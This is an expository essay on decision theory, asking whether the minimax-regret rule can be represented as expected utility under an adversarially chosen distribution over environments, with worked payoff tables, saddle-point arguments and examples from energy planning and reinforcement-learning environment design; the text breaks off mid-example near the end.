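# Whether minimax regret can be represented as expected utility under an adversarially chosen distribution over environments

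## The decision problem, regret, and what counts as a representation

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when their results depend on some unknown feature of the world and nobody can assign probabilities to that feature. For each option, one finds the most it could fall short of the best result available in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option for which this worst shortfall is smallest. Infrastructure planners often use it, sometimes under the name "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a typical example. British energy planners want to know how much home heating will run on hydrogen in 2040 and how much on electric heat pumps. That depends on government action, technology and changing attitudes, and Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to it.

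Expected utility is the usual alternative to minimax regret, and the orthodox rule in economics. The chooser assigns a probability to every possibility, averages each option's results using those probabilities as weights, and takes the option with the highest average. Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but someone who attends only to worst cases behaves rather like someone playing against an opponent, and probabilities can describe an opponent's moves. So perhaps a minimax-regret chooser is an expected-utility maximiser who lets an adversary set the probabilities. Whether that is right depends heavily on how much one requires of a representation.

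### Payoffs and regrets

The unknown feature is the environment parameter, θ, called a state of the world or a scenario in older work. The options are policies, π, and the menu is the set of policies available in a given decision. A policy and a parameter together determine a payoff, U(π, θ). Payoffs here are utilities, numbers scaled so that averaging them makes sense, so expected payoff is the same as expected utility. The menu and the set of parameters are both finite.

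The regret of a policy under θ is the best payoff that any policy on the menu gets under θ, minus the policy's own payoff:

R(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret over all θ, and a minimax-regret policy is one whose maximum regret is the smallest on the menu. The older maximin rule selects the policy whose worst payoff is highest, without comparing its payoffs with those of other policies in the same environment.

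Two policies and three parameters are enough to pull the two rules apart.

| | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff of B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Best payoff on the menu | 2 | 8 | 10 | |
| Regret of A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Regret of B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin picks B because B's payoff is always at least 2, while A's can be 0. Minimax regret picks A because A's payoff is never more than 2 below B's, while B's can be 5 below A's. A does worse than B under two of the three parameters, but this doesn't affect either rule, since both compare only the worst entry for each action.

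If the three parameters have probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the expected payoff of A is 6p2 + 10p3 and that of B is 2p1 + 8p2 + 5p3. Since the probabilities sum to one, A's expected payoff minus B's is 7p3 − 2, so an expected-utility maximiser picks A when p3 is above 2/7, picks B when it is below, and is indifferent at 2/7.

This person ranks the policies the same way whether they average payoffs or regrets, at least as long as both policies face the same distribution. Anderson and Zachary point out that, for costs, minimising expected regret is equivalent to minimising expected cost. The expected value of the "best payoff" row is the same for A and B, so it drops out of the comparison. With equal probabilities, A has expected payoff 16/3 and expected regret 4/3, B has 5 and 5/3, and both pairs add up to 20/3. Minimax regret therefore differs from expected utility because it uses the maximum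 regret instead of the average.

### Where the rule came from

The worst-case approach to statistics goes back to Abraham Wald. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces his work from a first paper in 1939 to the book *Statistical Decision Functions* in 1950. Wald treated a statistical problem as a choice of action under uncertainty, and later as a game against Nature. When no probabilities over the states were available, he suggested, with some reservations, choosing the procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss. By "loss" he meant negative income, so his rule was in effect maximin.

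In his 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage replaced the quantity in Wald's formula with the difference between the most one could have earned in a given state and what one did earn. This difference is regret as defined above. Savage preferred to keep the word "loss" because he thought "regret" was emotionally charged and might suggest that the chooser always finds out how much they lost by choosing wrongly.

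He made the change because maximin can make evidence useless. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, describes a man about to use a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1 whatever its condition. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. If he has a free test that is right nine times in ten, any plan that lets him use the ladder after a good result has an expected payoff below −1 when the ladder is defective, because the test is sometimes wrong. Under maximin he therefore replaces the ladder whatever the test shows. Under minimax regret, following the test is better than ignoring it, because its maximum regret is 0.9, compared with 2 for always replacing the ladder (when it is sound) and 9 for always using it (when it is defective).

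According to Savage, Wald regarded the regret version as Savage's invention. Economists often also credit the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans for *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (Niehans, 1948), a paper on price formation. Savage's 1954 book also contains his axiomatic defence of expected utility, and he later listed minimax rules, in the preface to its second edition, among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had grown up with.

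Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum, compares rival decision rules by the axioms, or general conditions, that each satisfies. Puppe and Schlag (2006) restate these axioms with small changes in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Maximin and minimax regret satisfy many of the same axioms. Both rank every pair of policies, give the same ranking however the parameters are labelled, and rank one policy above another if it does better under every parameter. Neither ranking changes when one parameter is split into two with identical payoffs.

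The last condition rules out one simple way of turning minimax regret into expected utility, which is to give every parameter the same probability, as Laplace's "principle of insufficient reason" does. In the example, this rule picks A, as minimax regret does. But if θ1 is listed twice, each of the four parameters gets probability 1/4, and B has the higher expected utility, 17/4 against 16/4 for A. The regrets are unchanged, so minimax regret still picks A.

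*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), gave the rule a new use in machine learning. They wanted to train software agents in simulated environments, such as mazes, without a human having to specify how often each kind of maze should come up. An adversary that proposes whatever maze the agent does worst in soon proposes unsolvable ones. Choosing mazes by regret avoids this, because no policy can do better than the agent in an unsolvable maze, so the regret is zero. They therefore trained a second agent alongside the first and rewarded the adversary for mazes in which the second outscored the first. They also claimed that minimax regret can be represented as maximising expected payoff, using a rule Λ(π) that assigns each policy π its own distribution over environments.

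### What a representation might have to do

"Represent" has an established meaning in decision theory, best known from Savage's 1954 theorem. As Giocoli explains the result, anyone whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms has one utility function and one probability distribution such that they prefer one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The same distribution reproduces the person's whole ranking of acts, not only the top choice, and does not change with the options on offer. This matters for rules like minimax regret because, as Anderson and Zachary summarise, a rule that does not imply probabilities will break at least one of the axioms in some circumstances.

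One can relax this standard in several ways, and people who say that minimax regret "is really" expected utility against an adversary have usually relaxed it without saying so.

In Savage's theorem, the distribution does not depend on the decision at hand. But regret is measured against the best payoff on the menu, so an adversary who wants to cause regret will in general choose a distribution that depends on the menu. The distribution could also depend on the policy being judged. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the worst expected regret that any distribution can inflict on a policy is the policy's maximum regret, which the adversary reaches by putting all the weight on the parameter where the policy's regret is largest. In that sense maximum regret already is an expectation under an adversarial distribution, but that distribution differs between policies. Against A the adversary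 chooses θ1 or θ2, and under either of those B is the better policy. If the chooser switches to B, the adversary moves to θ3, where A is better. To stop this cycle, either the adversary must commit to one distribution before the chooser replies, or each distribution must serve only to grade the policy it was made for.

We must also decide what the representation should reproduce. It could be the full ranking of the menu by maximum regret, or only the exact set of minimax-regret policies. The weakest requirement is that at least one minimax-regret policy maximises expected utility, though policies that are not minimax-regret might maximise it too.

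The difference between the last two matters because minimax regret often leaves ties. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes an agent that faces two T-shaped mazes it cannot tell apart. The goal is in opposite arms, and the reward is 1 for the right arm and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 1 in each maze. The collection also includes ordinary mazes, where regret never exceeds 0.9. So among agents that toss a coin in the T-shaped mazes, one that fails every ordinary maze has the same maximum regret as one that solves them all, and both count as minimax-regret policies. An exact representation would have to give both the same expected utility.

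The coin toss raises the remaining choice, which is whether to allow randomised policies, meaning lotteries over the deterministic ones. Savage, who credits the idea to Wald, gives the example of a reader who cannot decide between two detective stories and flips a coin. In the running example, playing A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7 gives an expected regret of 10/7 under every parameter. The maximum regret of A alone is 2, and every other mixture has a maximum expected regret above 10/7. The mixture is better than A only if the adversary chooses θ without seeing the result of the draw. Otherwise, its expected regret would be 20/7, and A alone would be better. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, include the availability of such lotteries in the description of a problem, since some choosers can commit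 to a random device and some cannot.

Randomising also makes the exact standard much harder to meet. Savage notes that an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to all of its ingredients, because a weighted average cannot exceed all of its terms. Any single distribution that makes the 5/7 mixture optimal must therefore make A and B optimal too. Under minimax regret, however, the mixture is strictly better than both, so a fixed distribution can meet only the weakest standard here. But lotteries also make general existence results possible. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, observe that the general existence of minimax strategies depends on convexity (any weighted average of two available strategies is also available), which randomising can provide.

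Whether an adversary's distribution can turn minimax regret into expected utility depends on which policies are allowed and what the distribution must do. If randomised policies are allowed, one fixed worst-case distribution, which statisticians call a least favourable prior, makes the minimax-regret policy one of the policies that maximise expected utility. If each policy can have its own distribution, expected utility also reproduces the minimax-regret choice, and for deterministic policies it reproduces the ranking too. But if one distribution must work for every menu of policies, as in Savage's theorem, the representation fails, because adding a policy that nobody chooses can reverse the order in which minimax regret ranks two others.

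## The case for one fixed worst-case distribution

The oldest way to turn a minimax rule into expected utility comes from Wald's zero-sum game between a statistician and Nature, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) called a distribution over states "least favorable" if the lowest average loss the statistician can achieve is at least as high under it as under any other distribution. He showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a procedure that minimises the maximum loss also minimises the average loss under a least favourable distribution. The concept already appears in his first paper on decision theory, according to his biography on MacTutor, an online history of mathematics archive.

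The theorem holds for any table of losses, including a table of Savage's regrets. For regrets, the least favourable distribution is the fixed worst-case distribution over θ. The argument is short when there are finitely many policies and parameters and randomised policies are allowed, so it follows in full.

### From expected regret to expected utility

Take any distribution P over θ and hold it fixed. The expected regret of a policy π is

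E_P[R(π, θ)] = E_P[max over π′ of U(π′, θ)] − E_P[U(π, θ)].

The first term on the right is what someone would get on average if they always learned θ before choosing. Since π doesn't appear in it, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility on any menu, as it was for A and B. In *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) prove the same identity for sequential problems. In these problems, a policy is a plan for acting over many steps, and a payoff is the expected total reward.

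The first term doesn't affect the chooser, who compares policies under one distribution, but it does affect the adversary, who compares distributions. In the running example, an adversary who wanted to keep payoffs low would put all the weight on θ1, where no policy can get more than 2. The best reply is B, which maximin also recommends. B has no regret under θ1, so this distribution doesn't help an adversary who wants to cause regret.

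In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) study agents that learn by trial and error in an unknown environment. They work with regret because an adversary who minimises utility could choose environments in which every reward is zero.

### Letting the adversary commit first

Since a policy's maximum regret is also the largest expected regret that any distribution can inflict on it, the minimax-regret value is

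min over π of max over P of E_P[R(π, θ)].

In this formula the chooser moves first and the adversary answers each policy with its own distribution. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures*, a set of lecture slides, has the phrase "least favorable to δ" for such an answer to a procedure δ. Wald's least favourable distribution is a different thing, because it has to be the same for every policy. To get it, we reverse the order of moves:

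max over P of min over π of E_P[R(π, θ)].

Moving second is never a disadvantage in a game like this, so the second value can't be larger than the first. If the chooser can only play A or B outright, it is smaller. Suppose the adversary commits to a probability p3 for θ3. A has a regret of 2 under both θ1 and θ2 and none under θ3, so its expected regret is 2(1 − p3). B's is 5p3. The chooser will take whichever is smaller, and the adversary does best by making them equal:

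2(1 − p3) = 5p3, so p3 = 2/7, and both expected regrets are 10/7.

If the chooser has to commit first, the best available choice is A, which has a maximum regret of 2. The adversary gains the difference of 4/7 by seeing the policy before choosing the distribution.

Randomising removes this gain. If the chooser plays A with probability q, the expected regret is 2q under θ1 and θ2, and 5(1 − q) under θ3. The two are equal at q = 5/7, where the expected regret is 10/7 under every parameter.

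The chooser can now guarantee that expected regret is at most 10/7, and the adversary can guarantee that it is at least 10/7.

This is an instance of John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. In any zero-sum game where both players have finitely many options and may randomise over them, the value is the same whichever player moves first. The theorem applies because expected regret is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. It is the sum of the entries in the regret table, each multiplied by the chooser's probability for that policy and the adversary's probability for that parameter. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same reasoning for learning agents, after noting that an agent that randomises as it goes along can always be rewritten as a lottery over deterministic plans.

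Now let V be the common value, π* a minimax-regret policy and P* a worst-case distribution. Under P* no policy has an expected regret below V, so π* has at least V. No distribution can push the expected regret of π* above V, so under P* it has at most V. In one line,

V = min over π of E_P*[R(π, θ)] ≤ E_P*[R(π*, θ)] ≤ max over θ of R(π*, θ) = V.

All the terms must be equal, so π* has the lowest expected regret achievable under P*. The best-payoff term is the same for every policy, so π* also has the highest expected utility under P*.

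The pair (π*, P*) is a saddle point, meaning each is a best reply to the other. In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove this connection for losses in general. They also prove the converse, that if a saddle point exists, its policy minimises the worst case and its distribution is a worst-case distribution. The derivation therefore works wherever a saddle point exists, which requires some further conditions outside the finite case.

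Wald also recommends the converse as a quick way to check a guess. If a policy is a best reply to some distribution, and its maximum loss equals its average loss under that distribution, then the policy is minimax and the distribution is least favourable. For the mixture with q = 5/7 and the distribution with p3 = 2/7, both losses are 10/7. Every other policy averages at least 10/7 under this distribution, so its maximum loss can't be lower.

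### What the worst-case distribution looks like

The calculation fixes only the probability of θ3. The remaining 5/7 can be split between θ1 and θ2 in any proportion, because A's regret is the same under both, and so is B's.

| p1 | p2 | p3 | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | Expected best payoff | Expected regret of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | 0 | 2/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 | 30/7 | 10/7 |
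| 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 | 35/7 | 35/7 | 45/7 | 10/7 |
| 0 | 5/7 | 2/7 | 50/7 | 50/7 | 60/7 | 10/7 |

Moving weight from θ1 to θ2 more than doubles the chooser's expected payoff. The adversary is indifferent to this shift because the best available payoff rises by the same amount, leaving expected regret unchanged.

These probabilities depend on the regrets, not on how likely each parameter is. Suppose A's payoff under θ3 were 13 instead of 10. B's regret there would rise from 5 to 8, and the worst-case probability of θ3 would fall from 2/7 to 1/5. θ3 would be no less likely to occur, but because B's regret under it is larger, a smaller probability would be enough to keep the chooser indifferent between A and B. Parameters that cause little regret can get zero probability. If there were a fourth parameter under which A and B did equally well, the adversary would give it no weight, however plausible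 it was.

A more sympathetic reading is that the worst-case distribution is the one under which learning θ is most valuable, and this is probably the best argument for taking it seriously as a stand-in for belief. The adversary maximises the smallest achievable expected regret. By the formula for expected regret, this minimum is the average payoff of someone who learns θ before choosing, minus the best average payoff available to someone who doesn't. That difference is the value of learning θ. In the example, it is 10/7 when p3 is 2/7, and less for any other p3.

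Grünwald and Dawid call the smallest achievable expected loss under a distribution its generalised entropy. When the task is to forecast probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic, this is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. On this reading, someone with no grounds for any particular probabilities adopts those that make their ignorance matter most to the decision. The game provides an argument for maximising entropy, which some people have long recommended as a way of choosing probabilities, although Grünwald and Dawid say they do not intend to advocate or criticise the practice.

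The statistician James Berger (1985), whose textbook is a standard reference for the worst-case prior, begins its chapter *Minimax Analysis* by conceding that minimax analysis is inconsistent with the axioms of rational behaviour that lead to Bayesian analysis. This doesn't conflict with the saddle-point result, because the axioms concern a person's preferences across many decisions, while the worst-case distribution is calculated from the regret table for one of them.

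### Supporting a policy and singling it out

Under each distribution in the table above, A and B have the same expected utility, so every mixture of them does too. The minimax-regret mixture maximizes expected utility, but so does playing B every time, which has a maximum regret of 5. The worst-case distribution therefore doesn't single out the minimax-regret policy.

No other distribution would single out the mixture either, because, as Savage noted, an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to all of its ingredients. The number 5/7 therefore comes from the condition that the adversary has no reason to change the distribution, not from the chooser's expected utility. If the chooser played A every time, an adversary who could revise the distribution would take the weight off θ3 and raise the expected regret to 2. Someone who believed P* and wasn't worried about anyone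 revising it would have no reason to prefer the mixture.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that a best reply to the worst-case distribution may not be a minimax policy, even though they prove that its expected regret under that distribution equals the minimax value. In one of their experiments, with two possible environments, the worst-case distribution has two deterministic best replies, each better in one environment and worse in the other. The minimax-regret policy mixes them and has the same regret in both environments.

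By the saddle-point argument, every minimax-regret policy is a best reply to P*. If P* has only one best reply, that reply must be the minimax-regret policy, so maximizing expected utility under P* gives exactly the same result as minimizing maximum regret. Grünwald and Dawid also allow several best replies, provided they have the same expected loss as one another under every distribution the adversary could have chosen.

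The two simplest examples involve an event that either happens or doesn't. In both, someone who knew the outcome could avoid all loss, so regret equals loss.

In one example, the chooser must guess which of two outcomes will occur and loses 1 for a wrong guess. The worst-case distribution gives each outcome a probability of one half. Under that distribution, either guess has an expected loss of 1/2, as does any lottery over the two. But only a fair coin toss keeps the expected loss to 1/2 whichever outcome occurs. Grünwald and Dawid comment that the worst-case distribution is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the minimax choice here.

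In the other example, the chooser announces a probability q for the event and receives a quadratic penalty, called the Brier score, of 2(1 − q)² if the event happens and 2q² if it doesn't. The worst-case distribution again gives each outcome probability 1/2. But the expected penalty is now (1 − q)² + q², which is smallest only at q = 1/2. Announcing 1/2 is therefore the only best reply, and it is also the minimax choice.

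The two problems differ because the forecaster has a good compromise. Announcing 1/2 gives a loss of 1/2 whatever happens, while tossing a coin to choose between announcing 0 and 1 gives an expected loss of 1. In the guessing problem, the only compromise is to choose between the two guesses at random.

We can change the running example in the same way by adding a policy M with payoffs of 1, 7 and 9. M never has the best payoff, so the regrets of A and B don't change, and M's regret is 1 under every parameter. M is now the minimax-regret policy, even with randomisation allowed. Any distribution with p3 between 1/5 and 1/2 is a worst-case distribution, and strictly inside that range M is the only best reply.

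A unique best reply guarantees that expected utility selects the right policy, but not that it ranks the other policies as maximum regret does. Maximum regret gives the order M, A, B. Expected utility gives the same order if p3 is between 2/7 and 1/2, but puts B ahead of A if p3 is between 1/5 and 2/7.

The T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues are like the guessing problem. The worst-case distribution puts probability one half on each of the two indistinguishable mazes and none on the ordinary ones. Two coin-tossing agents, one that fails every ordinary maze and one that solves them all, have the same expected utility under this distribution, as an exact representation would require. But an agent that always turns left also has that expected utility, even though its maximum regret is 2.

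Being a best reply to some distribution is a fairly weak property by itself. Wald proved, again under conditions, that if a procedure is not a best reply to any distribution, some other procedure is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. So almost any sensible choice maximises expected utility under *some* distribution, and even B does so whenever p3 is below 2/7. At the saddle point, the supporting distribution also makes the smallest achievable expected regret as large as possible. One can find it by solving that maximisation problem, without knowing which policy minimax regret selects, and that policy is then sure to be among the best replies.

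### Which oracle to measure regret against

Regret compares the chooser with somebody better informed. So far this has been an oracle who knows θ. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider a weaker oracle, who knows only the distribution P that θ comes from and plays a best reply to it. Regret against this oracle is

max over π′ of E_P[U(π′, θ)] − E_P[U(π, θ)].

The maximum is now outside the expectation instead of inside it. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) had already presented both versions as possible losses in a game between an agent and Nature.

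Suppose θ1 and θ2 each have probability 1/4 and θ3 has probability 1/2. An oracle who knows θ averages 7.5. The best policy for someone who knows only these probabilities is A, which averages 6.5, while B averages 5. B's expected regret is 2.5 relative to the oracle and 1.5 relative to A. The difference of 1 is the value of knowing θ. It is the same for every policy, so both kinds of regret rank policies the same way when the distribution is fixed.

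They also agree if the chooser moves first. For any policy, the adversary can maximize regret by putting all the weight on a single θ, and an oracle who knows that distribution also knows θ. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a policy's maximum regret is the same against either oracle, so the minimax-regret value is also the same.

If the adversary moves first, the chooser sees P and plays a best reply to it. The weaker oracle does the same, so the chooser's regret is zero for every P. In the running example, the adversary therefore can't force any regret by moving first, while a chooser who moves first can't guarantee regret below 10/7. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game against the weaker oracle has no value, meaning that the order of moves matters, whenever two of the possible environments have no optimal policy in common. This is true of θ1, where only B is optimal,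 and θ3, where only A is, and most problems in which uncertainty makes a difference contain such a pair. Since the chooser's minimum regret is zero under every distribution, maximising that minimum can't identify a worst-case distribution.

The minimax theorem fails here because regret against the weaker oracle isn't linear in P. Blending two distributions can lower the oracle's payoff below the average of its payoffs under each. The oracle gets 2 if θ1 is certain and 10 if θ3 is certain, which average 30/7 with weights of 5/7 and 2/7. But if the adversary blends the two certainties into a single distribution with those weights, an oracle that knows only the blend gets 20/7, the same as the chooser, so regret falls from 10/7 to zero.

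The adversary can avoid this loss by keeping the distributions separate. In a version of the game that Grünwald and Dawid analyse, Nature draws a distribution at random, the oracle knows which one was drawn, and the chooser knows only the probability of each. They prove that this game does have a value, under conditions that cover the finite case. Here Nature could draw the distribution that always gives θ1 with probability 5/7 and the one that always gives θ3 with probability 2/7. The chooser's expected regret is 10/7 again, because an oracle who knows which of these distributions Nature drew also knows θ.

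## When a fixed worst-case distribution exists

The saddle-point argument assumed finitely many policies and parameters, and a chooser who can randomise. But an unknown such as future demand can take any value in a range, and planners deciding whether to build a power line would find it hard to justify tossing a coin. Without these assumptions, a minimax-regret policy may not maximise expected utility under any distribution.

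### When some distribution supports a policy

We assume for now that the problem is finite and set the adversary aside. A distribution supports a policy if no policy on the menu has a higher expected utility under it. Such a distribution exists exactly when no randomised policy has a higher expected utility than the given policy in every environment θ.

If a lottery over policies beats π under every θ, then no distribution over θ can support π. Under any distribution, the lottery has a higher expected payoff than π. So does at least one policy in the lottery, because the lottery's expected payoff is a weighted average of its policies' expected payoffs.

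The other direction needs some geometry. It adapts an argument from the proof of a more general theorem by Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*. For each lottery m, write down its advantage in expected payoff over π under each of the n parameters:

d(m) = (U(m, θ1) − U(π, θ1), …, U(m, θn) − U(π, θn)).

Each lottery is now a point in n-dimensional space. These points form a convex set D, because a mixture of two lotteries is another lottery. The points whose coordinates are all positive form another convex set, Q. If no lottery beats π everywhere, D and Q have no point in common, and by the separating hyperplane theorem some flat surface divides them. In algebra, there are weights w1, …, wn, not all zero, such that

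w1d1 + … + wndn ≤ w1q1 + … + wnqn for every point d in D and every point q in Q.

The policy π is in D, at the point where every coordinate is zero, so the right-hand side is never negative. No weight can be negative, because if w1 were, a point q with a large enough first coordinate would make the right-hand side negative. Since Q has points as close to zero as we like, the left-hand side is never positive. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities under which no lottery has a higher expected payoff than π.

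A policy with the smallest maximum regret among all randomised policies always passes this test. A lottery with a higher payoff under every θ would have less regret under every θ, and so a smaller maximum regret. But if the chooser compares only deterministic policies, the one with the smallest maximum regret can fail, because a lottery the chooser excluded may have a higher payoff under every θ.

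At a saddle point, the policy must pass the test, and the distribution that supports it must also be the adversary's best reply to it. In the running example with only A and B on the menu, some distributions support A, but the adversary's best reply to A isn't one of them.

The policy at a saddle point has the smallest maximum regret of any lottery, so a deterministic policy π can belong to a saddle point only if no lottery has a smaller maximum regret than π. If π meets this condition, the saddle-point argument applies to it. Policy A fails the condition because mixing it with B lowers the maximum regret from 2 to 10/7. M, the policy with payoffs of 1, 7 and 9, meets the condition.

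### Deterministic policies that no distribution supports

Dennis and colleagues give an example with six policies and five environments. One policy, called "steady" here, earns 75 in every environment. Each of the other five policies earns 0 in one environment and 100 in the remaining four.

| | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | θ4 | θ5 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
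| Rival 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rival 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rival 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rival 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rival 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal mixture of the rivals | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

Of the six deterministic policies, the steady one has the lowest maximum regret. But the payoffs of the other five add up to 400 in every environment, so their expected payoffs average 80 under any distribution. At least one of them therefore has an expected payoff of 80 or more, while the steady policy's is 75, so the steady policy does not maximize expected payoff under any distribution.

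By the hyperplane argument, some lottery must beat the steady policy in every environment. Picking one of the five rivals with equal probability does so, and lowers the maximum regret from 25 to 20. No lottery can get below 20, because when the five environments are equally likely, each rival has an expected regret of 20 and the steady policy has 25.

Dennis and colleagues use the example to argue for minimax regret. They count a payoff of 75 or more as success and a payoff of 0 or less as failure. They prove that if the gap between success and failure is wide enough, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret picks such a policy. Maximising expected utility under a fixed distribution doesn't always do so, as the example shows. However, this advantage depends on leaving out lotteries. With lotteries allowed, minimax regret picks the equal mixture, which fails one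 time in five in every environment. Its expected payoff of 80 is in the success range, but no single run earns 80.

The same failure can occur with only three policies and three parameters. In an example by Anderson and Zachary, the entries are costs, and the lowest cost under each parameter is zero, so the costs are also the regrets.

| | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
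| y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal mixture of y and z | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Minimax regret picks x. For x to have the lowest expected cost, it would have to cost no more than z, so

4p1 + 3p2 + 3p3 ≤ 5p1.

This requires p1 to be at least 3/4. But then y has an expected cost of at most 5/4, while x always costs at least 3. So x can't have the lowest expected cost under any distribution.

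Anderson and Zachary use the example to argue against a common defence of minimax rules, that they treat all scenarios alike and so should give results similar to those of equal probabilities. With equal probabilities, x has the highest expected cost of the three policies, at 10/3, compared with 7/3 for y and 5/3 for z.

In both examples, the minimax-regret policy is a compromise between policies that each do very badly in some environment. It is a poor compromise because choosing among those policies at random gives a better expected result in every environment. M was a good compromise by this standard, since every mixture of A and B has a maximum regret above 1.

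### Blending options instead of randomising

Some decision-makers can get the benefit of a lottery without randomizing. Suppose a fund can divide its money between two investments, A and B, and its payoff is the average of their payoffs, weighted by the share of money in each. Putting 5/7 of the money in A and 2/7 in B then gives an actual regret of 10/7 under every parameter, not just an expected regret of 10/7.

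Anderson and Zachary credit Alexander Shapiro and Anton Kleywegt with a general result of this kind. It applies when there are finitely many scenarios, the decisions form a convex set, and the cost or regret in each scenario is a convex function of the decision, meaning that a blend of two decisions costs no more than the average of their costs. Under these conditions, a solution to the minimax problem also minimises expected cost for some assignment of probabilities to the scenarios.

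This is because replacing any lottery over decisions with the average decision doesn't raise the expected cost in any scenario. Lotteries therefore can't lower the minimax regret, which is the condition for a deterministic policy to belong to a saddle point. Delatte (2026) makes the same replacement in *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems*, for statistical problems where the chooser sees some data before acting.

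Convexity also limits how many scenarios matter. Anderson and Zachary prove that at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice when the decision consists of n numbers, provided the solutions are unique. A planner choosing only the capacity of a power station can therefore delete all but two scenarios and get the same answer. If the regrets are convex, there is then a worst-case distribution that puts all the probability on those two. Anderson and Zachary see this as a weakness. Planners adopt minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities, but their decision may then depend on an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios.

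None of this helps with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a power line, because half of a line doesn't provide half of the benefit. The bound on the number of scenarios also fails for these decisions. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects to accept or reject in which five scenarios all affect the choice.

### Infinitely many parameters

Duanmu and colleagues note that the minimax theorem for statistical problems with finitely many parameters holds even when there are infinitely many procedures. Problems with infinitely many parameters are harder because a worst-case distribution may not exist.

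Suppose the chooser names a whole number m and the environment is a whole number n. The chooser's payoff is 1 for a win (m larger than n), 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. For every n there is a larger number, so the best available payoff is always 1, and regret is 0 for a win, 1 for a tie and 2 for a loss. This is a relabelled version of an example that Duanmu and colleagues take from Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook.

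If the chooser commits first, any lottery they use puts almost all of its probability on numbers below some bound, so the adversary can name a number above that bound and bring the expected regret as close to 2 as they like. If the adversary commits first, the chooser can do the same and bring it as close to 0 as they like. The two values therefore remain 2 and 0 even with randomisation.

Duanmu and colleagues point out that every distribution is least favourable in this problem, because none can force the chooser to do worse than the others can. Knowing that a least favourable prior exists is therefore of little use unless the two values are equal.

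The usual way to exclude such cases is to require the parameter set to be compact, but compactness alone isn't enough. For sets like these, compactness means that every sequence of parameters has a subsequence that converges to a parameter in the set. The whole numbers are not compact, but they become so if we add a point at infinity as their limit. At infinity, every number the chooser could name is too small, so every policy gets −1 and the regret is zero. The adversary therefore gains nothing from the new point, and the two values are still 2 and 0.

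The missing condition is upper semicontinuity, which means regret at a limit point is never lower than the limit of the regrets along any sequence leading to it. In the example, a policy's regret is 2 at every large n but 0 at infinity. The policy's payoff is −1 at every large n and at infinity, so the drop in regret comes from the best available payoff, which is 1 at every whole number but −1 at infinity. A problem can therefore satisfy the continuity condition for payoffs but fail it for regrets.

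Duanmu and colleagues prove a version of Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem in which the order of moves makes no difference and a least favourable prior exists if the parameter set is compact, every policy's expected loss is upper semicontinuous in θ, and the minimax value is finite. Under somewhat different conditions, including a limit on how fast the loss can change with θ, they also prove that distributions over finitely many parameters can come arbitrarily close to the minimax value. A planner who replaces a continuous range of demand with a fine enough grid therefore loses little.

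#### Equal values without a worst-case distribution

The two values can agree even if the parameter set is not compact. Delatte proves that they agree, and that a minimax policy exists, when the set of possible actions is compact, the loss at a limit of actions is no higher than the limit of their losses, and the distribution of the data meets a technical condition. These conditions don't guarantee that a worst-case distribution exists.

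The standard example is estimating an unknown quantity θ, which can be any real number, from one measurement x. The measurement error is normally distributed with variance 1, and the penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and θ. Someone who knew θ would incur no penalty, so the penalty is also the regret.

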